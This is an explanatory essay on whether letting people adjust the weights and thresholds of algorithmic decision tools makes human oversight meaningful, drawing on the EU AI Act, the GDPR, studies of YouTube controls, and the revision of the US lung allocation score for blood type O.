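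Plain-language phrases can also serve as labels for a model's numbers. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a system that learns a person's preferences from her choices and expresses them in phrases she can edit. Each phrase corresponds to a direction in the model's internal representation, so a structured edit changes the learned preferences themselves. In preregistered experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, these edits improved predictions of the participants' other choices. The experiments are better evidence for verbal corrections than any of the tests with ordinary prompts, but participants edited phrases tied to numbers rather than writing free-form instructions.

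A decision made with a weighted sum is easy to repeat, because the same weights and values always give the same ranking. To repeat a chat, the planner would need the whole conversation, the order of the options, the settings and the exact version of the language model, which its provider may have withdrawn. LAPPI avoids part of this problem because anyone with a saved copy of the scores, times and limits can rerun the solver, though GPT-4 might give different scores if someone typed the same description again.

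Sliders also leave a more useful record than plain-language instructions. CritLens can export a report with the ranking, the weights, the scores and quotations from the reviews. If the planner has to explain her choice to the city council, the councillors can dispute a specific number, such as a weight of 0.4 for the environment. A chat log would show them what she asked for, but not how much it affected the ranking.

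## What does the law require a human overseer to be able to do?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists what the people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems must be able to do. High-risk uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating people for credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The law divides the duties between a provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. A retailer that buys a hiring tool is a deployer, and the recruiter who checks the tool's rankings is an overseer.

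### The five abilities in Article 14

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14* (official text as amended in July 2026) lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | The overseer must be able to | What this acts on |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Nothing (inspection) |
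| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | The overseer's own judgment |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Nothing (inspection) |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether to use the system, or one output |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation, or stop it safely | The running system |

None of the five points requires the overseer to be able to change a priority weight, a decision threshold or a learned parameter. Point (d) applies "in any particular situation", so it concerns the case at hand. For example, the recruiter can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist.

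The phrase "intervene in the operation" in point (e) is the only one that might cover adjustment. Raising a threshold while a system is running is an intervention in the ordinary sense, and Herrmann uses the word for temporary changes of this kind. But point (e) requires only that the overseer be able to either intervene or interrupt the system, so a provider that supplies a safe stop button has probably done enough.

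Article 14 doesn't forbid adjustment either. Providers choose which oversight measures to build into the system or identify for the deployer to put in place, and a threshold with several tested settings could be one of them.

The Act requires more oversight for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. This adds a second person to check the output but does not give the first more control over the model.

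The Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk apply a similar standard. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the guidelines explain that a high-risk system remains high-risk if the person placed between it and the decision can't overturn its output.

### Providers correct the model and deployers report faults

The provider is responsible for the model itself. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists the requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data governance, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment against these requirements before supplying it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* includes corrective action among the provider's later duties.

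The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer duties that mostly concern how people use the system. The retailer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It has to tell job applicants that it is using the system on them.

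If the retailer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. So a recruiter who finds a serious fault in the model can have it switched off, but the Act gives her no right to correct it. Moving a threshold is part of normal use if the instructions say customers may do so. Otherwise, moving it may breach the retailer's duty to follow the instructions.

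These duties do not apply yet. They are due to start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set the later ones. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

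Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt from these rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A retailer with a hiring tool from 2026 therefore has a reason to avoid significant changes to the tool's design.

### When an adjustment makes the deployer a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. According to Schnurr, a substantial modification is a change, made after the system is on the market or in use, that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or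 alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

Schnurr applies this to a retailer whose hiring tool ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. (The Centre on Regulation in Europe published Schnurr's paper in a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.) The first two answers in the table follow from the definition, and the others are Schnurr's.

| What the retailer does | What changes | Is it a substantial modification? |
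|---|---|---|
| Rejects one recommendation | One output | No |
| Moves the shortlist cut-off within a range that the initial assessment covered | Decision threshold | No, because the assessment foresaw it |
| Changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through the vendor's own settings screen | Weights and threshold | Unclear |
| Retrains the model on the past year's applications | Learned parameters | Unclear |
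| Uses the tool for promotions, with attendance data and a new video analysis feature | Purpose, inputs and functions | Probably |

The third row is the most important for user control, because the retailer is using controls that the vendor supplied. Schnurr points out that such a change may alter the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same. For example, lowering a cut-off lets more people through, but may do so unevenly between men and women. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Adjusting a weight is a much smaller change than either, but the test is the effect of the change, so a small change could still meet it. The definition doesn't exempt temporary changes either.

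Suppose the tool undervalues experience in small shops and the recruiter has to correct 100 rankings by hand. The retailer remains a deployer no matter how many rankings she corrects. If the retailer instead changes the weight that causes the problem, it might become the provider and need a new conformity assessment, so a cautious legal department would prefer that she keep correcting the rankings by hand.

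Article 25 therefore probably discourages adjustment, though nobody has had to obey it yet. Some of the discouragement is reasonable, because someone has to test the changed model again. The burden may be smaller than it looks. Schnurr cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. The original provider also has to help the new one. Since the 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, and a company that withholds it can face a penalty. The original provider doesn't have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

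Vendors could remove most of the uncertainty by having a range of weights and thresholds assessed before they sell the tool. Recital 128 already allows something similar for systems that keep learning. Changes to these systems are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. The FDA's change control plans for medical software work on the same principle. But a wider assessment costs the vendor more, and Schnurr notes that vendors can choose how broad to make it. If a vendor chooses a narrow assessment, its customers have to pay for reassessment to change anything it doesn't cover.

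An assessment of one tool can also miss how adjusting it affects another tool. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan declared in advance, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. The ward system may then perform worse even though nobody has modified it.

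A company can become a provider by changing a model's purpose, even if it does not change the model itself. Schnurr describes a company that uses a carefully written prompt to have a general-purpose language model rank CVs. This use makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider when its personnel staff merely ask a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates.

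The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 25 and 26. Schnurr wants them to include lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, and to clarify whether changing the weights through a vendor's settings screen counts as substantial.

### Controls over a social media feed

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, comes closer to a right to adjust, though for ordinary users rather than professional overseers. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, along with any options for modifying or influencing them. These parameters are the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees, not the learned numbers inside a model. The platform must also give the reasons for their relative importance.

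If a platform offers several options for ordering content, Article 27 requires it to let users choose between them at any time, through a control that is easy to reach from the feed itself. It does not require a platform to create any options, so a platform with a single fixed ranking can comply by describing it. Under Article 38, very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In the terms of the planner's example, users can choose between two models but have no say over the weights in either.

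An option is also of little use if the system later reverses the user's choice. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling, but later switched them back to the profiled one. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the choice persist.

Evidence from before these rules applied shows that a control can work without doing what its label suggests. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for Mozilla, analysed data from 22,722 YouTube users who had installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Users were randomly assigned to groups, and clicking the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none, depending on the group. The study then measured how many later recommendations resembled the rejected videos.

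| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to block whole topics or viewpoints. This is a fair defence of "Don't recommend channel", where YouTube promises only to remove one channel, but a weaker defence of "Not interested", since a user who clicks it presumably wants fewer videos of that kind.

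Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) got a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tested ways to remove that topic from the recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average, more than any other method, but had little effect on the recommendations shown beside a video.

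The two results are compatible. The automated accounts had short histories and kept rejecting a single topic, while Mozilla's volunteers had years of varied viewing and went on using YouTube as usual. The button can change a feed, but a person may have to use it far more persistently than most people would. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users by Liu and colleagues, 44% didn't know the button existed.

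Switching to another ranking method has a more predictable effect than this kind of feedback. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The switch changed their feeds considerably, but not always in ways they would have chosen.

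Article 27 does not specify how much effect an option must have. A platform could offer a menu of interests that users can find and change at any time, and still give their choices very little weight.

### Decisions without a human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a narrower rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. For the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that organisations can take cues from the GDPR when planning AI oversight.

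Article 22 can apply to a decision-support tool even when a person makes the final choice. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. European data protection authorities have also advised that a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. A bank can meet that standard by letting its staff approve a loan despite a low score, without letting them change how the model calculates the score.

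California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that use it for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans, must comply from January 2027. To count as involved in a decision, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A reviewer can meet all three conditions without access to the model's weights or thresholds.

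## Would the power to adjust make human oversight meaningful?

A reviewer's involvement can satisfy the law without providing meaningful oversight. Whether oversight is meaningful depends on what people want from it. Some want to be sure that somebody remains responsible for what the system does, while others mainly want the system to harm fewer people.

### Two accounts of meaningful oversight

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it two conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn into advice for designers. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, changing its behaviour when those reasons change and ignoring irrelevant factors. The second, "tracing", requires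 at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, so that others can fairly hold her responsible.

Neither condition requires the user to be able to adjust the model. A system can follow the reasons of a designer or a legislator, and the responsible person can be someone who never sees an individual case.

Being able to adjust the software doesn't by itself make oversight meaningful either. In an example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, an employer uses software that scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark, but nobody explains how the software produces the scores. The employer can change who passes by moving the mark, yet can't say what a candidate just below it lacks.

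Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to act well
- self-control: she can choose an action and carry it out, which an exhausted person may not manage
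- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks

In their view, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. How much of each condition the overseer needs depends on the task.

The table applies both accounts to inspection, override and model adjustment.

| | Inspection | Override | Model adjustment |
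|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | None: the output stays the same | In the cases that somebody corrects | In all later cases, if the parameter can express the reason |
| Tracing | Helps someone understand the system | Someone can answer for single decisions | Someone can answer for the pattern of decisions, if she understands the change |
| Causal power | None | One case at a time | Every case the setting covers |
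| Epistemic access | Provides some | Requires knowledge of the case | Also requires knowledge of everyone else the change affects |
| Self-control | Little effect | Her attention must last through every case | She can make one change without time pressure |
| Fitting intentions | Little effect | Ill will harms people one by one | Ill will can harm many people at once |

Inspection alone fails on both accounts, because a person who can only watch can't prevent anything. Being able to override a recommendation can be enough. In Sterz and colleagues' example of a tool that assesses university applications, an overseer may only need to disregard a bad recommendation and report the problem to the provider. They count adjusting parameters as one form of oversight but don't require it.

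Being able to adjust the model gives an overseer more causal power and makes the other conditions more important. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer who overrides high rankings for applicants of colour. If he could change the model's weights, he might achieve much the same result by favouring schools with mostly white pupils, without overriding any individual rankings.

The strongest argument for adjustment under "self-control" is that checking every case is tedious. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn the AI's weaknesses and look for errors there, or to concentrate on borderline marks. Someone who finds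 a faulty marking rule this way would do better to change the rule than to correct its results for the rest of the afternoon. (The workshops explored what overseers need and did not compare the two.)

### When many errors share a cause

Suppose a benefits office runs 1,000 applications through a tool that flags possible fraud. The tool gets 100 of them wrong, all because it gives too much weight to irregular income. These numbers are invented.

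If reviewers catch 40% of the 100 errors, 60 remain, assuming they never overturn a correct result. If they also overturned 5% of the 900 correct results, they would add 45 errors, bringing the total to 105, more than if nobody had reviewed anything.

Lowering the weight on irregular income could correct all 100 errors at once. But a mistaken change exposes all 1,000 applications to a new error. Say that it fixes nothing and makes another 150 results wrong, for a total of 250. If q is the probability that the change is right, the expected number of errors is

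(1 − q) × 250

This is below 60 only if q is greater than 0.76, so an office that is less than 76% sure of its diagnosis should leave the weight unchanged and keep reviewing.

It can also combine the two. If reviewers still catch 40% of the remaining errors, a mistaken change leaves 150 errors. The office could also test the change on old applications first. If the test exposes four out of five mistaken changes, and the office keeps the old weight in those cases, the average after a mistaken proposal is 0.6 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250) = 78 errors.

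| What the office does | Errors if the change is right | Average errors if it is mistaken | How likely the change must be right to beat review alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the weight | 0 | 250 | 76% |
| Change the weight and review cases | 0 | 150 | 60% |
| Preview the change and review cases | 0 | 78 | 23% |

So the case for adjustment depends heavily on whether the office has a good preview and keeps its reviewers. With both, it is worth acting on a rather uncertain diagnosis, but with neither, doing so is too risky.

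The example also depends on the errors sharing a cause. If the 100 errors had 100 different causes, no single change could fix them all. A new weight also couldn't help if the tool lacked an input it needed, such as whether an applicant does seasonal work.

### Green's argument against human review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) studied 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on the public sector's use of algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. They all assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and Green argues that nearly all the evidence is against this.

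People tend to misjudge when to follow an algorithm and when to overrule it. London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges often depart from risk scores, typically to detain people whom the tool would release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations don't reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong advice more.

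Seeing a risk score can also shift a reviewer's priorities. In simulated court decisions, people who saw one gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, without realising it. Officials may therefore not reliably add what the algorithm leaves out. A tool with explicit priority weights might handle this better than a judge's memory, though these experiments did not test that.

Green's second claim is that human review makes bad tools seem acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court doubted the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, but let judges consult it in sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. The Supreme Court also relied on the sentencing court's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the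 court's doubts about accuracy and fairness still apply.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Operators have caught automated errors in some settings, and research has identified conditions that help them. They also describe a design in which the system offers a short list of answers that very probably contains the right one, and a person chooses from it. This was more accurate on some tasks. Green also acknowledges a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff screening reports of child neglect overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

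Green's evidence is about overriding outputs and reading explanations, so it doesn't show that people are bad at changing models. He recommends that officials improve or stop using an algorithm they don't trust without frequent overrides, and that they alter an algorithm to account for anything important it ignores. But he gives this task to the agency that runs the algorithm, and the laboratory findings on control give little reason to think frontline staff would do it well.

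The point about legitimacy applies to adjustable tools too. An agency that defended a tool by saying "our staff can overrule it" could now say "our staff can tune it". Neither defense addresses the objection that the agency shouldn't use a tool such as facial recognition at all. Green thinks that even perfect review would make such objections harder to press, and letting staff adjust the tool might have the same effect.

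### What can go wrong with personal settings

Suppose two caseworkers in the same office choose their own thresholds for investigating a family, one at a 20% risk of neglect and the other at 30%. If 12% of families fall between these values, whether those families are investigated depends on which caseworker picks up the file. Patients may reasonably want different thresholds for their own biopsies because each patient bears the consequences, but a family doesn't choose its caseworker's threshold.

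Locking everyone to the same threshold would remove the difference between a 20% threshold and a 30% one. It wouldn't guarantee equal treatment, because caseworkers could still override the tool in different ways, as the judges did. If thresholds aren't locked, an office that records them can at least see the difference.

Adjustable weights can also hide a decision that somebody has already made. Suppose the city planner wants public transport to win. She only has to move 0.07 of the weight from congestion to the environment. The new environmental weight of 0.27 is hard to call unreasonable, and the council sees a calculation that appears to favour public transport on its merits.

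A ban on changing weights after seeing the scores would prevent this, but it would also stop people from learning what they want, which they often discover only when they see the trade-offs. A less restrictive rule would let the planner change the weights but require her to record the original ones and apply the new ones to the city's other projects as well. If she isn't willing to apply them elsewhere, they probably don't express a general priority. She may still have a good reason to prefer public transport here, but then she should override the recommendation openly and explain why.

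The third problem is that the people overseeing a system can be blamed for its errors. Green describes how, after police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, even though the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If the investigators had also chosen the match threshold, the companies could have blamed them even more easily.

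Such an excuse is sometimes fair. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. A hospital makes a real choice when it picks a threshold from a tested range, knowing the expected misses and false alarms, but a nurse with an unexplained slider does not. Sterz and colleagues call a control that makes no relevant difference a "pseudo-option", and it gives its user no more causal power than having no control at all. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call the result an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means.

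People seem to notice whether their choices are real. In a drone oversight experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had a meaningful choice. Real control may therefore make overseers feel more responsible, though feeling more responsible may not help them prevent crashes.

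### Dividing control between people and institutions

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In "real-time" oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. In "systemic" oversight, developers watch how the system performs over many patients and recalibrate, redesign or retrain it. "Compliance" oversight enforces rules and contracts, for example when a compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining. On this view, someone must be able to adjust the model, but the radiologist doesn't need that power as long as someone acts on what she reports.

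Herrmann's work on "intervenability" gives frontline operators a larger role. Under his approach, they can temporarily change thresholds and rules to deal with an unusual situation without redesigning the system. But he wants these interventions to be exceptions. If users have to step in repeatedly, he thinks the organisation should reconfigure or replace the system. An organisation could therefore treat a growing number of similar interventions as a sign that the model needs a permanent change.

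The allocation of donor lungs in the United States shows how an institution can handle changes to a scoring formula. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer uses the formula to rank the patients who could receive them. A transplant hospital can decline an offer, and it can apply to a review board for an exception if it thinks a patient's score is wrong. But it cannot change the formula, which the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) controls.

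Until 2023, the system offered lungs to one category of patients after another, with hard boundaries between them, such as a fixed distance from the donor's hospital. OPTN replaced this with a score out of 100. To help set the weight of each goal in the score, it asked people to compare pairs of goals, such as saving the sickest patients first and choosing those likely to live longest after a transplant. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the answers of 196 people, 44% of them professionals at transplant hospitals and 31% patients. The table compares the weights OPTN adopted with those from the exercise, where six groups of respondents were counted equally.

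| What earns points | Weight in the consultation | Adopted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (poor survival without a transplant) | 18% | 25% |
| Good survival after a transplant | 19% | 25% |
| Being under 18 | 22% | 20% |
| Blood type, height or antibodies that make a match harder to find | 18% | 15% |
| Having donated an organ | 11% | 5% |
| Being close to the donor | 10% | 10% |

The groups disagreed. Only the hospital professionals ranked urgency first. People who work in organ procurement ranked past donors first, while every other group put them last or second to last. Respondents spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise, and Alcorn warns the committee in charge not to treat it as an opinion survey.

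The committee also used simulations, which predicted the best combined survival before and after transplants if each counted for 25%. Some people objected that survival after a transplant should count for less because doctors can predict it less reliably than survival on the waiting list. According to OPTN (2021), the committee kept the equal weights partly on ethical grounds. OPTN also told its board that the community wanted about a quarter for each. That is more than the table shows, though an average that counted every respondent equally may have been higher.

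So the consultation informed the weights but did not determine them. Its main advantage over a planner's private slider is that anyone can read the weights, the reasons and the objections. The weights also apply to every patient in the country.

### The blood-type correction

The new system started on 9 March 2023 and soon showed a serious fault in how it treated patients with blood type O. These patients can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, who are about half of all donors. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports that their transplants fell from 308 in the three months before the change to 276 in the three months after. They made up about half of the waiting list, but their share of transplants dropped from 45.8% to 35.4%.

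OPTN's simulation had predicted the opposite. It let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so many of the additional type O transplants it predicted were impossible. Because of this prediction, the committee had decided not to give type O patients more points.

Blood type had a weight of 5 points, but almost nobody received many of them. The system converted the share of incompatible donors, s, into a rating between 0 and 1:

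rating = (100ˢ − 1) / 99

For type O, s is 0.50, which gives a rating of 0.091 and therefore only 0.455 points. The committee rescaled s so that type O counts as 1 and made the curve less steep:

new rating = (25ᵗ − 1) / 24, where t = s / 0.50

| Blood type | Old points | New points |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.455 | 5 |
| B | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

A type O patient might be three points behind a type A patient before blood type is counted. The old blood-type points gave her an advantage of 0.41, which left her behind, while the new ones give her 4.70, which puts her ahead. The published weight for blood type was 5 before and after the revision, so anyone who inspected only the weights would have missed the change.

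The committee also kept its priorities. It had always wanted patients of every blood type to have fair access, but it had been wrong about which numbers would achieve this. It compared 11 new rating scales on access, deaths on the waiting list and travel distances, and took public comments for two weeks. The new points took effect on 27 September. ISHLT, an international society of heart and lung transplant specialists, supported the revision and noted that it had come much faster than earlier ones.

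*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared about six and a half months before the revision with the same length of time after it. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29%, after adjustment for differences such as urgency and height, but was still the lowest of any blood type. The paper also estimated what would have happened if the new points had applied from the start, with the same total number of transplants. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants and type A patients about 49 fewer. About five fewer type O patients and four more type A patients would have died, and total deaths would have been almost unchanged at about 105.

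The revision therefore made access fairer without saving more lives overall. This was a comparison over time, not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed. Lungs also travelled further, with the median distance rising from 379 nautical miles before the revision to 417 in the first three months after it, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*.

Case-by-case control could hardly have solved this problem. By mid-August 2023, 16 patients had received exceptions to the part of the score that includes blood type. In the months before the revision, 1,371 adults with type O were on the waiting list at some point. A hospital could argue for one of its own patients, but seeing that the formula disadvantaged all patients with type O required national figures.

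Central control also had drawbacks. OPTN's mistake affected the whole country at once, and type O patients waited more than six months for the correction. A central institution can also miss a problem that exists at only one hospital. Doctors there need a way to protect the patient they are treating and a way to request a review of the formula, which is of little use unless someone has to respond.

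### Safeguards for an adjustable model

These arguments support safeguards: limits on what people can change, previews of the effects, a log of changes, review by someone else, and a way to undo changes. The evidence for these safeguards is uneven, and most of it is about changes to outputs rather than to models.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | One extreme setting affects everyone | Experiments on limits for changes to single forecasts; apparently none on limits for weights or learned parameters |
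| Previews | The user can't foresee the effect on other people | Used in GAM Changer and in lung allocation; they can mislead |
| Logs with reasons | Weights that somebody picked to justify an answer; unfair blame | In business forecasting, asking for reasons reduced harmful changes to outputs |
| Review by somebody else | Bad intentions and overconfidence | Used in lung allocation; apparently no controlled test for model changes |
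| Monitoring and reversal | A mistake that passes every earlier check | Monitoring exposed the blood-type problem within about four months |

A limit on changes to a forecast caps the harm directly, but the same is not true of changes to a model. Even a limit of 0.07 on changes to a weight would let the planner reverse her tool's recommendation. A designer would do better to limit a change's effect on recommendations, for example by requiring approval for any change that alters more than 2% of them.

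A preview's accuracy depends on its test cases and assumptions. In the film-review experiment, the gain people saw on the screen did not carry over to new reviews. OPTN had experts and a national simulation but still predicted the wrong direction of change. Previews should therefore be tested on cases that played no part in the tuning and report results for different groups, and somebody should compare the predictions with what happens afterwards.

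Having to give reasons can discourage good changes as well as bad ones. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand because they can't think of a good enough explanation. A short note may be enough for a temporary change to one case, but a permanent change to the model everyone uses should require a full justification.

Green proposes a review process in which an agency publishes its reasons for using an algorithm and evidence that staff can oversee it, and obtains public or democratic approval before it starts. Developers would test the arrangement first on lay people and then on practitioners. The proposal covers the adoption of algorithms, but major changes to existing ones could go through the same steps. This process would be far too slow for the pump operator who needs a different threshold this week, so Herrmann's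 self-expiring changes would suit her better.

Being able to reverse a change limits how long a mistake lasts. In the benefits office, the mistaken change added 150 errors over 1,000 applications. If the errors are evenly spread and the office restores the old weight after 200 applications, the change adds only 30. Those 30 applicants still have the wrong result until somebody finds them and reopens their cases. A transplant team can't correct a wrong allocation this way once the lung has been transplanted.
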